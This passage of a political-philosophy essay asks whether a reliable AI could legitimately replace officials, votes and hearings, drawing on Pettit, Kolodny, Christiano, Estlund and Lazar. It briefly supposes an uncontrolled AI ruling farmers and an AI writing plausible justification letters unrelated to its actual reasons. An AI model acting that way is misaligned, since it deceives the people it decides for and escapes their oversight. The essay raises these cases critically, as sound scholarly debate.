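Sparks and Jayaram reply that even a rule imposed by the powerful is better than letting the powerful decide each case on a whim. They cite the republican Frank Lovett, who points out that once rules are public, people in a weaker group know where they stand and don't have to curry favour. But they accept that this is not enough for most republicans, and that the bank's algorithm would fail Pettit's conditions. An automated system promotes freedom fully only if the people's representatives introduce it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it uses only factors that everyone can accept. Appeals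 to a human official bring discretion back in, but at least the original decision didn't depend on anyone's will.

In *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*, Müller (2023) argues that algorithms make rule more predictable and less discriminatory but leave the hierarchy in place, because the people who deploy them keep their power over everyone else, though they can use it in fewer ways. On this view, automation does not solve the problem of political authority, even if nobody can complain of being subordinate to an algorithm.

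Suppose a welfare ministry replaces 500 clerks with one AI. Claimants no longer have to please the clerks, and Sparks and Jayaram are right that this is a gain. But Müller is right that claimants still live under the minister, and her power may have grown. Clerks sometimes refuse to carry out a cruel order, or fail to because they lose a file, while an AI that follows her instructions exactly will do neither. Which point matters more depends on who controls the minister.

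### Domination without a dominator

Dorothea Gädeke's work suggests a different objection, that people can suffer domination even when no agent dominates them. Sparks and Jayaram discuss her example of an armed mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower any visitor, but Gädeke thinks he dominates only the women, because he would face effective punishment for attacking a man. This difference comes from norms that give women a lower standing, and those norms disempower women whether or not a mugger turns up. Gädeke calls this systemic domination. If she is right, taking human wills out of the administration of the law might leave this domination in place.

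Neither Pettit nor Kolodny accepts Gädeke's account as it stands. Pettit thinks the mugger dominates whomever he has the opportunity to rob. Kolodny thinks that what Gädeke calls domination is social hierarchy. He quotes her example of a taxi driver who passes a person of colour and picks up the white person standing behind them. The driver's behaviour expresses a hierarchy, though he doesn't interfere with anyone's choice. Kolodny adds that it is hard to speak of domination when nobody can identify the dominator.

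Automation could preserve this kind of wrong, whatever we call it. If a taxi company trained a dispatching system on its drivers' past choices, the system might keep passing over the same people, even with no prejudiced driver left to blame. But as with the mortgage lender's algorithm, the problem is mostly that the system applies the wrong standard. An AI that reliably treated people as equals would send the cars to whoever was next in line.

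### Someone to blame

Sparks and Jayaram admit that a prison sentence from a machine would make most people uneasy, even if it were perfectly just. They explain this unease by saying that the theories they rely on mostly identify relationships to get rid of. Anderson also wanted people to live together in a democratic community, and automation may remove some good relationships with officials.

One suggestion is that a judge should be someone who could herself be put on trial. That is true of any judge in principle, but judges seldom face the courts they sit in. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson think it is enough that the roles *could* have been reversed, since the judge can then see her decision as one that a community of equals imposes on its own members. Sparks and Jayaram reply by imagining a society that picks some children at random and makes them rulers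 for life. Anyone could have been a ruler, but nobody would call the rulers' decisions democratic.

Sparks and Jayaram suggest that we also judge the people who judge us. When an official decides about us, we can blame or resent her for it, and she is likely to feel it, which may affect how she uses her power over us. For comparison, they describe a marriage in which the partners share every decision equally and can complain to each other, but neither is affected by the other's anger. Such a marriage seems to lack something important. People can criticise an automated system, but it makes little sense to resent one. They could resent its designer, but he is far from the decision and may truthfully say that he didn't foresee it.

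Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure how much this matters, since society is not a marriage. Their example of the bureaucrat also raises a problem, because we can blame him only if the rules left him a choice. Otherwise we can only complain to him. So it makes sense to blame only officials who have discretion, and that same discretion made them a threat to our freedom. A society therefore can't remove all of the domination without losing some of this relationship.

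### An ideal AI at the border

Branford thinks AI would fail the test of relational equality even if it worked perfectly, and he uses border control as his example. Many existing systems treat some people as less important than others. Germany rejects around 22% of African visa applicants and around 2% of North Americans and Australians. Applicants fill in forms that leave no room for their circumstances, and those who are rejected often get no specific reason. Giving every application proper attention would take a huge number of staff, so AI looks promising. It could apply the same criteria to everyone, consider far more about each person, and never get tired.

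Branford first objects that real systems learn from biased records and reduce people to data. Setting those problems aside, he argues that when a country turns a migrant away, its citizens exercise power over her through a chain of officials. That relationship is unequal, and the citizens ought to mend it. To relate to her as an equal, whoever assesses her has to recognise her as someone with moral claims. An AI can imitate this recognition but cannot give it. He concludes that a country that hands the assessment to an AI replaces the relationship with something that isn't one, instead of improving it.

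He compares this to feudal lords who let the weather or a roll of the dice decide what happens to their serfs. The lords could then say that they were not treating anyone as an inferior, since the dice decided.

The comparison works best as a warning against using AI to excuse citizens' power over migrants. The lords still own the land, chose the dice, and can stop using them when they dislike the result, so their relationship with the serfs is unchanged. Citizens who install an AI at the border likewise keep their power over migrants. Branford allows that the AI may only obscure the connection between citizens and migrants without breaking it. But then his argument gives citizens a reason to acknowledge their power openly, which they could do while using an AI. He also accepts some uses of AI, such as catching officials' mistakes, and grants that it matters whether applicants freely agree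 to an AI assessment.

His claim that an AI cannot recognise anyone as an equal rests partly on the fact that present systems lack a unified self and an understanding of the moral world, which better systems might or might not have. Suppose an ideal AI still lacked both, but would let in a woman whom a considerate official would have turned away by mistake. She would probably choose the AI. If it correctly turned her away, she might still feel that someone ought to have looked at her case, and whether anyone owes her that is a question about being heard.

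Sparks and Jayaram would remove relationships that put some people in other people's power. Branford wants to preserve relationships in which people could come to recognise one another as equals. Both views can appeal to Anderson, because she wanted people to be free of bad relationships and to have good ones.

### An AI that a few people control

Suppose three engineers at the water board can change the AI's instructions. They have only done so to improve the schedule, and the reliable-AI assumption guarantees that they will not use this power for worse ends.

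Pettit's theory condemns this arrangement because the guarantee is only that the engineers *will* not interfere for worse ends, not that they *cannot*. If water is essential to how the farmers live and work, and the engineers could cut it off at will, the farmers are in the slave's position with respect to the channel and have good reason to be polite to the three engineers. This would change if the engineers could not act alone, for example because an independent court had to approve any new instruction.

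It is also objectionable under Kolodny's theory, unless something tempers the engineers' power, as being able to move to another valley might. But if Pettit has understood Kolodny correctly, engineers who sincerely regretted their power and refused to use it might not be subordinating anyone. Republicans think it is a mistake to rely on such feelings. Viehoff's later view is the most tolerant, since it requires only that the engineers' position serve everyone's interests, counted equally. If the AI needs expert maintenance and this improves the farmers' crops, the engineers have more power but not a higher status.

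Sparks and Jayaram would say that having a settled schedule makes the farmers better off than if the engineers opened and shut the gates themselves, but they would not call the farmers free.

### An AI under everyone's equal control

Now suppose the farmers choose the AI's aims by equal vote, review them every year, and can replace it. The AI decides who draws water and when, and the engineers may only carry out repairs. On Kolodny's view, this arrangement largely answers the complaint about hierarchy. The farmers don't need to vote on each day's schedule, because they have equal control over the AI that produces it.

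Pettit asks for more than equal votes. He points out that Kolodny's formal standard of equal influence treats every pattern of votes as equally likely, so a group can have equal influence by that standard and still lose every time. The 15 tenants may be such a group. Pettit wants institutions that pass what he calls the tough-luck test. When a decision goes against someone, such as a decision to build a prison behind her house, she should have good reason to think it was bad luck and not the work of a hostile will. That requires laws that treat like cases alike, independent courts, and ways for individuals to challenge what the government does. Thomas Christiano defends equal votes for a different reason, as a public sign that everyone's interests count equally.

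An AI could make it easier for a majority to dominate individuals. Pettit argues that the people as a whole do not dominate each citizen, because they are a team with only a few ready-made plans, such as voting an official out, and no plan for targeting one person. But if 25 farmers can instruct an AI by majority vote to do anything, they no longer need to organise themselves. A majority could tell it to dry out one man's field, and it would work out how. Democratic control over a very capable AI would therefore need limits on what a majority may ask for, even if every farmer has an equal vote.

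Sparks and Jayaram's argument is strongest in this case. The farmers have replaced the warden's discretion with a system that has no agenda, and they control it together. They might miss having a warden they could confront. Equality alone does not settle whether people who approve an AI in this way still govern themselves, or what it takes for them to be able to withdraw their approval.

### An AI with a will of its own

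The theories disagree most about an AI that pursues its own aims and that nobody controls, for example a wise and kind one that runs the channel better than the farmers could.

Kolodny's theory gives surprisingly little reason to object to an AI that the farmers obey. On his view, people can be inferior only to other people, and the farmers are all equally powerless, so none of them is above another. According to Pettit, Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in itself, but thinks inferiority to another person is the clearer and more serious wrong. Kolodny excludes companies because he thinks it makes no sense to rank a person below a collective. A single AI that farmers talk to, obey and perhaps flatter is less like a collective, and a farmer who felt inferior to it would not obviously be making the same mistake.

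A republican will say that the farmers have a benevolent master. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representation of them. His definition does not require consciousness or feelings. An agent can dominate whether it has only a fixed set of plans or makes new ones for situations nobody foresaw. An AI that runs the channel through droughts and floods by working out what to do seems to qualify as an agent. It would dominate the farmers if it knew that it could interfere with their basic liberties and nothing but its own will prevented it.

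Sparks and Jayaram limit their claim in a similar way. In a footnote, they grant that people could properly blame a highly advanced AI if it had something equivalent to a will, though in 2022 they considered this a remote possibility. By the same reasoning, their argument that automation cannot dominate would no longer apply to such an AI. The republican case for replacing officials with machines depends on the machines not being agents, so it weakens as an AI comes to resemble an ideal official who thinks for itself.

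The AI's makers might have trained it so well that it would never try to harm the farmers. Republicans would reply that the farmers are still under its power, just as a slave is still under the power of a master who was brought up to be kind. A check that works whatever the AI's goals are, such as a gate the farmers can open by hand, would help. Republicans have a reason to keep the gate even if nobody ever uses it, while farmers who cared only about results would not.

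On Viehoff's later account, the AI's rule could be acceptable if the AI gave equal weight to everyone's interests, at least as far as status among the farmers is concerned. Unlike the speed camera, an AI with a will might also be something the farmers could blame for a bad summer, if it could understand resentment and care about it. They would then have both a master and someone to be angry with, much as they did under the warden.

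## Democratic procedures as equal treatment

Under an AI that nobody controls, the 40 farmers are equally powerless. If unequal votes were wrong only because they put some farmers above others, the farmers would not need votes at all. Some democratic theorists think equal votes also matter because the farmers disagree about what schedule would be fair and need a way to settle the question that treats each of them as an equal, including those who think the result is wrong.

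### Justice that people can see

Thomas Christiano develops this idea in detail. His argument, as Mladenović (2015) reconstructs it in *Public Equality, Democracy and Justice*, starts from human dignity. People can appreciate what is valuable, organise their lives around it, and create more of it. Christiano thinks this capacity gives them all the same moral status. Since justice requires treating like cases alike, he concludes that a society must advance everyone's interests equally.

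In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) defines a "common world" as one in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. He thinks many modern states fit this description, because so much depends on their laws, courts and schools. People in a common world have roughly equal stakes in how it develops.

But they disagree about what equality requires. They also make mistakes, and they favour their own interests, often without noticing. A farmer at the top of the channel may sincerely believe that water should go to the fields in the order it reaches them. If he drew up the schedule alone, it would probably disadvantage his neighbours, even though he meant them no harm.

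Everyone therefore has an interest in being able to correct other people's biases. Christiano thinks people also have an interest in being at home in the world, that is, in living in a society that makes sense to them, and in having others recognise them as equals. Because of these interests, a society must treat its members as equals in a way that they can, at least in principle, see. His example is a debtor who pays on the agreed day, straight into the creditor's bank account. The creditor has so many transactions that day that he can't tell he has been paid, and he telephones to ask about the money. The debtor has done what justice requires, but something is missing because the creditor can't see that he has done it, as he could have if the debtor had handed him the cash in person.

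The farmers disagree about which schedule would treat them equally, so they cannot see equal treatment in the schedule itself, but they can see that each of them has one vote and a chance to speak. Christiano concludes that when people need a binding decision despite such disagreement, only an equal say lets everyone see that the others treat them as equals. Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, stresses that this is unrelated to Rawls's pure procedural justice. Each farmer thinks some schedules really are better than others and tries, within the constraint of an equal vote, to get the best one adopted.

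Not every vote has this value. If an assembly clearly violates someone's democratic or liberal rights, or denies her a basic economic minimum, Christiano thinks its decision has no authority. Even a law that kept one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two would have none. So the value of an equal say is conditional, as Korsgaard's distinction allows, but it depends on whether the assembly respects certain rights, not on whether someone else would decide better. Christiano also thinks something is lost when a court has to step in to protect those rights, even if the court gets everything right, because the same decision made by the assembly would have had a kind of justice that no court can give it. A reliable AI's decision would lack that justice too.

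### A decider with no interests of its own

Arneson objected that a ruler who ruled justly year after year would show a commitment to equality as publicly as any vote could. Christiano replies that people without votes would have good reason to doubt that commitment. They know that rulers are biased and that people disagree about justice, so they will suspect that they have no say because their interests count for less.

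This reply is much weaker when the ruler is an AI with no interests of its own. The AI doesn't own the field at the top of the channel, and it hasn't shut some farmers out for the benefit of others, since none of them has a vote. It might have picked up biases from its makers, but the assumption that it is reliable rules out any that would make the results worse. A 2016 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians replies to Christiano that if people are biased, we should compare institutions and pick whichever works better. If Christiano's case rested only on bias, that comparison would now favour the AI.

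Disagreement about what equal treatment requires is harder to remove. The creditor can see from a bank statement that he has been repaid, because he and the debtor agree on the amount. But suppose the AI divides the water by need, and the man with the lower field thinks it should be divided by acreage. The AI can show him every step of its calculation, but he will see only that it treated him equally by a standard he rejects. If he had lost a vote, he could at least have seen that his judgement counted for as much as anyone else's.

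The man may have no reason to feel slighted. The blog post questions whether it is wrong to express the view that some citizens have worse political judgement than others, provided everyone's interests still count equally. The AI's rule expresses the milder view that all the farmers have worse judgement than the AI. As with Scanlon's symbolic value, this singles nobody out. The man's complaint would have to be that his judgement makes no difference to the place where he lives. Christiano's interest in being at home in the world may explain that complaint, though a farmer could feel at home under a schedule he understood and mostly agreed with.

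Christiano could also appeal to a principle he uses to defend representative government. He thinks an unequal distribution of something can be more just than an equal one if everyone gets more of it. Direct democracy distributes control more equally, but it makes no use of a division of labour, so it is bad at getting anything done. Even the least powerful citizen is likely to have more control over her society under representatives. By the same reasoning, the farmers are better off with votes, even slightly unequal ones, than with an AI that leaves each of them with no control. But an AI that carried out aims the farmers had voted for might do the job of representatives better, and Christiano's principle would then be a reason to use it.

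### Giving weight to opinions

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron also starts from disagreement but relies less on bias. He thinks people can disagree about justice in good faith because the questions are hard. They still need a common decision, since 40 farmers can't follow 40 schedules on one channel. Majority voting lets them act together without pretending to agree or playing down their opinions for the sake of consensus. It also gives each person's opinion the most weight it can have while everyone's counts equally, whereas tossing a coin would give their opinions no weight.

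This helps to explain why the outvoted should go along with the result. Viehoff (2014) argues in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that someone who disobeys a law in which everyone had an equal say fails to respect the others as equals. A farmer who opens his gate on the wrong night because he has worked out a better schedule is putting his judgement above that of his neighbours. If he got the schedule from an AI, he would have stronger grounds for thinking it better, but he would still be overriding them.

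An AI that decided for the whole village would treat the farmers' opinions as evidence. It would listen to a farmer's view of the soil because he might be right, and ignore that view once it knew more than he did. Respect in Waldron's sense means giving weight to an opinion whether or not it is likely to be correct. That respect is no less important when the AI is accurate, as long as the farmers still disagree.

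The farmers might stop disagreeing, however. The AI is assumed to be reliable, but the farmers may or may not believe that it is. If they all came to believe it, and also accepted the standard by which the AI is reliable, each would expect the AI's schedule to be better than his own. A vote would then be unanimous, so it would do no harm, but there would be no disagreement for it to settle.

### Fair deliberation without an outside standard

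In her earlier work, Fabienne Peter separated legitimacy from correctness more sharply than Christiano or Waldron. She called her view pure epistemic proceduralism. Most epistemic (knowledge-based) defences of democracy hold that debate and voting tend to find the right answer. Hannon's *Betting Democracy on Epistemology* explains that Peter found the epistemic value in the process itself. On her view, a decision is legitimate if people reach it by deliberating fairly as equals, so that each can offer reasons and criticise other people's. The decision doesn't also have to meet a standard outside the deliberation.

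Peter supports this with a dilemma about the usual epistemic defence of democracy. Showing that democracy finds right answers requires someone who can say which answers are right. If nobody can, democracy can't be defended by its accuracy, and if somebody can, people should follow her and voting is redundant. Peter's example is a town considering a new bridge, where the decision depends only on whether the bridge would be stable. The town engineer has the expertise to tell and concludes that it would be, so a vote would be pointless and possibly dangerous.

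Hannon thinks a defender of democracy can escape the dilemma by testing how well voting does on questions with fairly uncontroversial answers, then inferring that it also does well on other questions. The same kind of test could give people a reason to trust an AI.

Peter's earlier view provides quite a strong objection to letting the AI decide. If legitimacy doesn't depend on any outside standard, the AI's greater reliability by such a standard cannot make its decisions legitimate. The AI can no more deliberate for the farmers than it could play the four friends' card game for them. But Monaghan (2022), in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, observes that pure proceduralists reject any external standard for judging what a procedure produces, so they cannot say that a legitimate decision was a mistake. Most farmers who have watched a crop die after a fair meeting would want to say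 that the meeting's decision was legitimate but mistaken.

The bridge example, on the other hand, supports letting the AI decide. An AI that reliably answered most political questions would be like a town engineer for nearly everything. Peter seems willing to accept this consequence. Hannon reports that in a 2023 book Peter holds that legitimate decisions come from people with "cognitive authority", wherever there is enough evidence to establish that they have it. She agrees that the more widely people share standards for a decision, the less need there is to make it democratically. If an AI of proven authority took the place of those people, democratic decisions would be needed only where nothing established who was right. In the farmers' case, the engineer can judge how fast the lower field dries out, but perhaps not who should bear the shortage.

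### Where a fair procedure gets its value

Destri distinguishes two ways of valuing democracy apart from its results. On the intrinsic view, democracy is valuable in itself. Destri's example is Joshua Cohen, who defines democracy as free and public reasoning among equals and thinks this same feature makes it legitimate. Real governments only approximate this definition, and Cohen gives no principled way to say how close they must come. His view also gives little reason to care about democracy to someone who doesn't already.

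Destri prefers the extrinsic view, on which people realise some other value, such as equality, in the act of deciding democratically. So a standard such as Christiano's public equality can be independent of voting without being a standard for outcomes.

Faced with a reliable AI, an intrinsic proceduralist can say that government by AI isn't democracy and so lacks democracy's value. If a farmer asks what he is missing, she can only repeat the definition. An extrinsic proceduralist can tell him that he is missing equality, but she has to show that the AI doesn't provide it. Destri gives an example that should worry her. Citizens write proposals for laws on slips of paper, put them in a jar, and draw one at random. Like the lottery for military service, this satisfies Kolodny's kind of equality, yet hardly anyone would call it democratic. Destri concludes that relational equality may make democracy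 sufficient for legitimacy but cannot make it necessary.

An AI that nobody controls is like a jar from which people draw laws that happen to be very good. Unlike Kolodny, Christiano also requires that people be able to see that the procedure treats them as equals. But the jar could meet this requirement, because people could watch the draw and see that every slip had the same chance. To rule out the jar, Christiano probably has to rely on his other point, that votes give everyone some control, while the jar gives them almost none.

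### "What makes you boss?"

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2009) argues that fairness is not enough. If it were, people could skip campaigns and elections and flip a coin, which is just as fair. Almost nobody would accept laws made that way. Estlund thinks this is because we expect people's views to be at least somewhat intelligent, so that a vote does better than a coin.

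Waldron can answer that a vote, unlike a coin toss, gives weight to people's opinions. Vasić's *The Procedural Value of Epistemic Virtues* sets out Estlund's response. Under a voting rule that makes a proposal do worse the more support it gains, the result still depends on what people think, and everyone still has the same influence. To explain what is wrong with that rule, a proceduralist has to say that support for a proposal should count in its favour, which Estlund thinks goes beyond fairness. A proceduralist might accept this, since a rule that turns people's opinions against them does not obviously respect them. That would be a richer idea of respect, but it still wouldn't be about getting the right answer.

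Estlund accepts that there are truths about justice and that some people know them better than others, but he denies that this knowledge gives anyone the authority to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy." A doctor may know which operation her patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from his consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other justification.

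Estlund says the justification must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. Someone who believes that his race has a right to rule others will reject political equality, but his view is disqualified, so his objection doesn't count. Estlund doesn't settle which other views are disqualified. A qualified view can still be false. Even if the Pope had a pipeline to God's will, Estlund writes, a state would not be entitled to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The atheists don't accept that the Pope knows God's will, and their doubt is neither crazy nor vicious.

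So Estlund requires that a procedure tend to make correct decisions, at least more often than a random choice would, and that the case for it be acceptable to all qualified points of view. Among the procedures that meet both requirements, he thinks democracy makes the best decisions. He models its authority on that of a jury. A jailer who thinks the jury convicted the wrong man must not let him go, and neighbours who think it acquitted a murderer must not punish him themselves. The verdict binds them even if it is mistaken, though it would not if juries were no good at finding out who was guilty. They don't have to change their minds about the case. Similarly, Estlund thinks a vote gives outvoted citizens a reason to comply with the result but not to believe it is correct, whereas Rousseau thought they should conclude that they had been wrong.

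Estlund also argues that democracy's authority over people rests on what he calls normative consent. He thinks nobody can escape an authority by wrongly refusing consent to it. For example, if people had no courts and someone devised a good jury system, it would be wrong of them to refuse consent to its authority, so the jury would bind them anyway.

Some theorists defend the accuracy of democracy with a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet. If three voters are each right 60% of the time and vote independently, the majority is right about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648). With 41 such voters, it is right about 90% of the time. Estlund thinks the obstacles to applying this theorem to real democracies are fatal, and one obvious difficulty is that real voters influence one another. He thinks a more modest advantage is enough, and that it comes from people talking things over.

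Monaghan thinks "better than random" is far too low a standard. He imagines a barista who guesses whether each customer wants a cappuccino or a latte by flipping a coin that comes up "latte" 50.01% of the time. Every customer wants a latte, though the barista doesn't know this. He will tend to be right slightly more often than wrong, but he has hardly any justification for his beliefs. People can die because of political decisions, so Monaghan wants the procedures behind them to be highly reliable. If he is right, some existing democracies may fail this part of the test, and a reliable AI would easily pass it.

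### Could a reasonable person reject a proven AI?

The expert/boss fallacy applies to AI experts as well as human ones. Under the reliable-AI assumption, an AI may know better than people which schedule is fairest, but it doesn't follow that the AI has the right to impose it.

But what people can reasonably doubt depends on who the expert is. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, considers giving educated people more votes. He thinks someone could reasonably suspect that the educated come disproportionately from certain parts of society, and that this makes their judgement worse than their schooling suggests. That suspicion would be enough to block the proposal even if it were mistaken. An AI has no social class, though people might suspect that its makers' outlook had shaped it. So a similar objection is possible, but it is about different facts, and evidence might answer it.

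Suppose the AI has forecast the water in the channel for 20 summers and has almost never been wrong. A farmer who still denies that it can forecast has no good claim to stop the village from relying on it. Estlund doesn't specifically disqualify people who ignore overwhelming evidence, but his list of disqualifications is open-ended and could include them.

Suppose the AI concludes that in a drought the poorest farms should get water first, however little they grow. One farmer believes that justice rewards hard work. He accepts every forecast the AI has made but denies that it knows what justice requires. If the AI is reliable by a moral standard, he is mistaken, but a mistaken view can still count as qualified, and 20 years of good forecasts don't bear on his view of justice. He seems to be in the same position as the atheist. On Estlund's view, the village could leave the forecasts to the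 AI but would still have to vote on who gets water first.

If anything could put the AI's moral judgement beyond qualified disagreement, Estlund's theory would no longer protect democracy, because it favours the most accurate of the generally acceptable procedures, and that would now be the AI. The argument about consent would lead to the same conclusion. If it is wrong to refuse a court that makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 trials, it is hard to see how people could rightly refuse an AI that makes 10, once no reasonable person doubted the figures or had any other qualified objection. Estlund's case against expert rule depends on people having reasonable doubts about the expert. Christiano's depends less on such doubts, since he would still think something was lost when the assembly did not make the decision.

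### People ruled against their will

Another defense of voting is that citizens of a democracy obey only themselves. Estlund calls this hope a "Holy Grail" of democratic theory and doubts that anyone will find it. Democracy instead offers symmetrical subjection, in which nobody has any legal power over another person that the other person doesn't also have over them.

Rousseau thought that every citizen shares in a general will directed at the common good, so someone who obeys laws that express it is obeying his own will. Estlund points out that even if this were true, voting would only be a way of finding out what the general will was. An oracle that discovered it more reliably than voting would leave everyone just as free. A reliable AI could be that oracle, so defending elections on Rousseau's grounds also gives a reason to replace them with AI.

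A right against *asymmetrical* subjection is more modest, and it counts against giving some farmers extra votes. It counts less clearly against an AI that nobody controls, because no farmer would have legal power over any other. The farmers would all be subject to the AI, but Pettit and Kolodny disagreed about whether people have a right against that kind of subjection.

Estlund compares this right with an adult's right against paternalism. Parents may overrule a small child because the child is not competent to decide and would otherwise make serious mistakes. A competent adult doesn't lose her right just because somebody else would choose better. Almost everyone accepts that children shouldn't vote, so a defender of democracy needs to explain why the standard of competence shouldn't also exclude some adults. If people lose the right only by falling below a fixed standard, the farmers keep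 their votes when a reliable AI arrives, as they did on Brennan's competence principle. Estlund's examples suggest that it also matters how much better someone else would choose, but only for people below the standard.

He admits that his theory faces the same challenge, which is to explain why it should matter so much to satisfy all qualified points of view, many of them mistaken, if doing so means giving up much better and more just decisions. He suggests two possible answers, which a democrat could combine. Political equality might be important enough to outweigh the loss, or democracy might decide well enough that the loss is fairly small. The second answer gets weaker as the AI gets better, and a democrat who grants that the AI is reliable will have to say how much injustice she would accept for the sake of political equality.

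## Being heard and given reasons

A vote gives the farmers a say in rules for the whole village. But officials also decide individual cases, such as a person's benefits, visa or prison sentence, and there many people expect a hearing rather than a vote. American lawyers have long argued about why the state owes people a hearing, because the US Constitution guarantees "due process of law" without stating what the process is for.

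### Hearings as a safeguard against mistakes

In 1972 a government agency decided that George Eldridge was no longer disabled and stopped his benefits. It had sent him a questionnaire, read reports from his doctors, and invited him to reply in writing, but he could not make his case in person until after the payments ended. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that this procedure was enough. It weighed how much the benefits mattered to the person losing them, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what the safeguard would cost the government.

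On this test, a hearing is worth what it adds to accuracy. Suppose the agency reviews 10,000 files a year and gets 500 wrong, and that hearing everyone first would prevent 200 of those mistakes, or one for every 50 hearings. If a reliable AI reviewed the files instead, it might get 50 wrong, and hearings would prevent 5 of those. The agency would then have to hold 2,000 hearings to prevent one mistake. The benefits would matter just as much to the claimants, but on this test the agency would have almost no reason to hear them.

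*Procedural Due Process of Law, Civil* quotes a 1951 opinion in which Justice Felix Frankfurter gave a second reason for hearings. He thought nobody had found a better way than a hearing to get at the truth, or to generate "the feeling" that justice has been done. But that feeling is also an outcome, and a courteous AI might produce it too.

### Someone to reason with

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, quotes the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's complaint that the Court in *Eldridge* treated accuracy as the "sole purpose" of procedural protections. Mashaw explored an alternative based on dignity. He wrote that people need to explain and justify what they do, and that taking away their chance to do so denies their self-worth. Laurence Tribe, in *American Constitutional Law*, separated the rights to be heard and to know why from any right to a different result. He thought that being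 a person rather than a thing means at least being consulted about what others do with you.

A vet can diagnose a horse without asking it anything, and this does not wrong the horse. An agency that decides Eldridge's case from his file alone treats him a little like the horse, even if it gets everything right. This is the core of the dignity-based theory, and it explains why the agency owes a hearing to claimants who will lose as well as to those who might win.

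Mashaw's remark about self-worth can sound like a claim about feelings. If it is one, a hearing is good because it makes people feel better, and its value is instrumental. Tribe's version doesn't have this problem, because an official can fail to consult someone even if that person never notices or minds.

Huq doubts that dignity favours hearings before a human. A welfare claimant may have to listen while a powerful stranger discusses her failings, and the stranger may take a dislike to her. A machine that doesn't judge her character might leave her with more dignity. Huq adds that a criminal defendant usually speaks through a lawyer, in proceedings he can hardly follow, and that there is no real movement to simplify them for his sake. These are good objections to the hearings many people actually get, but they are weaker against the idea that officials should treat claimants as people to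 reason with, since a rushed and contemptuous hearing also fails to do that.

### Stating one's case

An AI can easily take a claimant's statement at any hour, but it is harder to say whether making a statement has any value if it never changes the result. Suppose an official has already signed the refusal and lets Eldridge talk for ten minutes out of politeness. This hearing is worthless, and perhaps more insulting than no hearing, because nothing he says could change the decision.

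But a statement may also change nothing because it contains no reason that the decider had overlooked. If Eldridge had given such a reason, the decision would have been different. A hearing seems to require only this openness to reasons, not a different result, so an AI that really takes his statement into account can provide one. The value of being heard then depends on whether the decider is willing to think again, and it doesn't disappear when the decider is nearly always right.

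A more capable AI might predict what Eldridge would say about his back and give it proper weight without asking him for a statement. It would miss nothing relevant, but nobody would have consulted him. He might also have chosen to leave out his worst symptoms because he didn't want strangers to read about them, or to talk mainly about wanting to work again. He partly decides what case to put forward, so even a perfect forecast of it is not the same as letting him make it.

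*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) gives a different account of what such a person can demand. Before harming someone because of a rule drawn from data, a decision-maker must be confident enough, given how serious the harm is, that this person is not an exception. A parole board can violate this right even if its refusal turns out to be correct. The right protects people from careless decisions but does not by itself give them a hearing, since a reliable AI could check very carefully for exceptions without ever speaking to the prisoner.

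In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) take a view closer to Tribe's. They hold that listening to people matters even when it improves nothing, and that a fair procedure can sometimes take priority over the best outcome. They contrast this with Sune Holm's view that, when doctors refer patients for treatment, only accuracy and fairness determine whether an algorithm's decisions are legitimate. Part of their support comes from experiments on voice, the chance to state one's case, but these experiments show what people care about, which may differ from what others owe them.

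### Getting reasons

If the agency replies only "refused", Eldridge can't tell whether it understood his case. Reasons would help him to appeal, or to apply again with better evidence. They would also complete the exchange that began with his statement, which is a benefit even if he has no grounds for an appeal.

People often object that AI systems can't give reasons because nobody understands how they work. Huq replies that human minds are opaque too, and that the best explanation of a complex algorithm may come from another machine. But an AI that writes well could produce a plausible letter that has little to do with why it refused the claim, and human officials write such letters too. Even if the AI's letter justified the refusal perfectly, Eldridge would learn only that a good reason existed, not that the AI had acted on it, and he would not have taken part in the reasoning that settled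 his case.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) argues that explanations matter mainly for another reason. He starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. Power over others always threatens their liberty, equality and control over their common life. Very good results may outweigh these objections but do not answer them. To answer them, those with power must use it for the right ends (substantive justification), in the right way (procedural legitimacy) and with the right to do so (proper authority).

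Procedural legitimacy has three parts:

- Power must extend no further than its purpose requires.
- Those who hold it must follow clear public rules, treat like cases alike, and let people see and answer the evidence against them.
- The people they govern must be able to challenge their decisions and eventually replace them.

Lazar argues that authority has to come from the governed community through democratic procedures, and that neither legitimacy nor authority can exist in secret. Suppose a town uses a computer to appoint 100 litter constables at random, tells only the constables, and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up a crisp packet that you didn't drop. He can't show that the town appointed him, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the constable authority over you.

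Citizens must therefore be able to find out whether those who govern them do so legitimately, which requires explanations. For Lazar, a reasonably competent citizen should be able to learn which rules an AI applied, what evidence it used, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the decision, and which people were responsible for it. He doesn't ask for an account of every calculation inside the AI. His example is Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of notices demanding repayment of benefits. An explanation of its decisions revealed that it averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied.

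On Lazar's argument, the agency owes its explanation mainly to the public. If it reached the right decision about Eldridge by an illegitimate procedure, Lazar thinks Eldridge may often have no valid complaint, but everyone else does, because they have a right to determine who exercises power and how. The government must be able to explain its decisions when the public asks, but it need not write to each claimant. So Lazar gives a strong reason to publish how the AI works and a weaker one to answer Eldridge's letter.

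One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would prefer a drug that works better, even if nobody knows why, to one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine is special because trials can show that the drug works, and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, whose interests are aligned with theirs. Governments often can't test their predictions this way. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts another arrest, nobody will ever know whether the defendant would have been arrested again if released.

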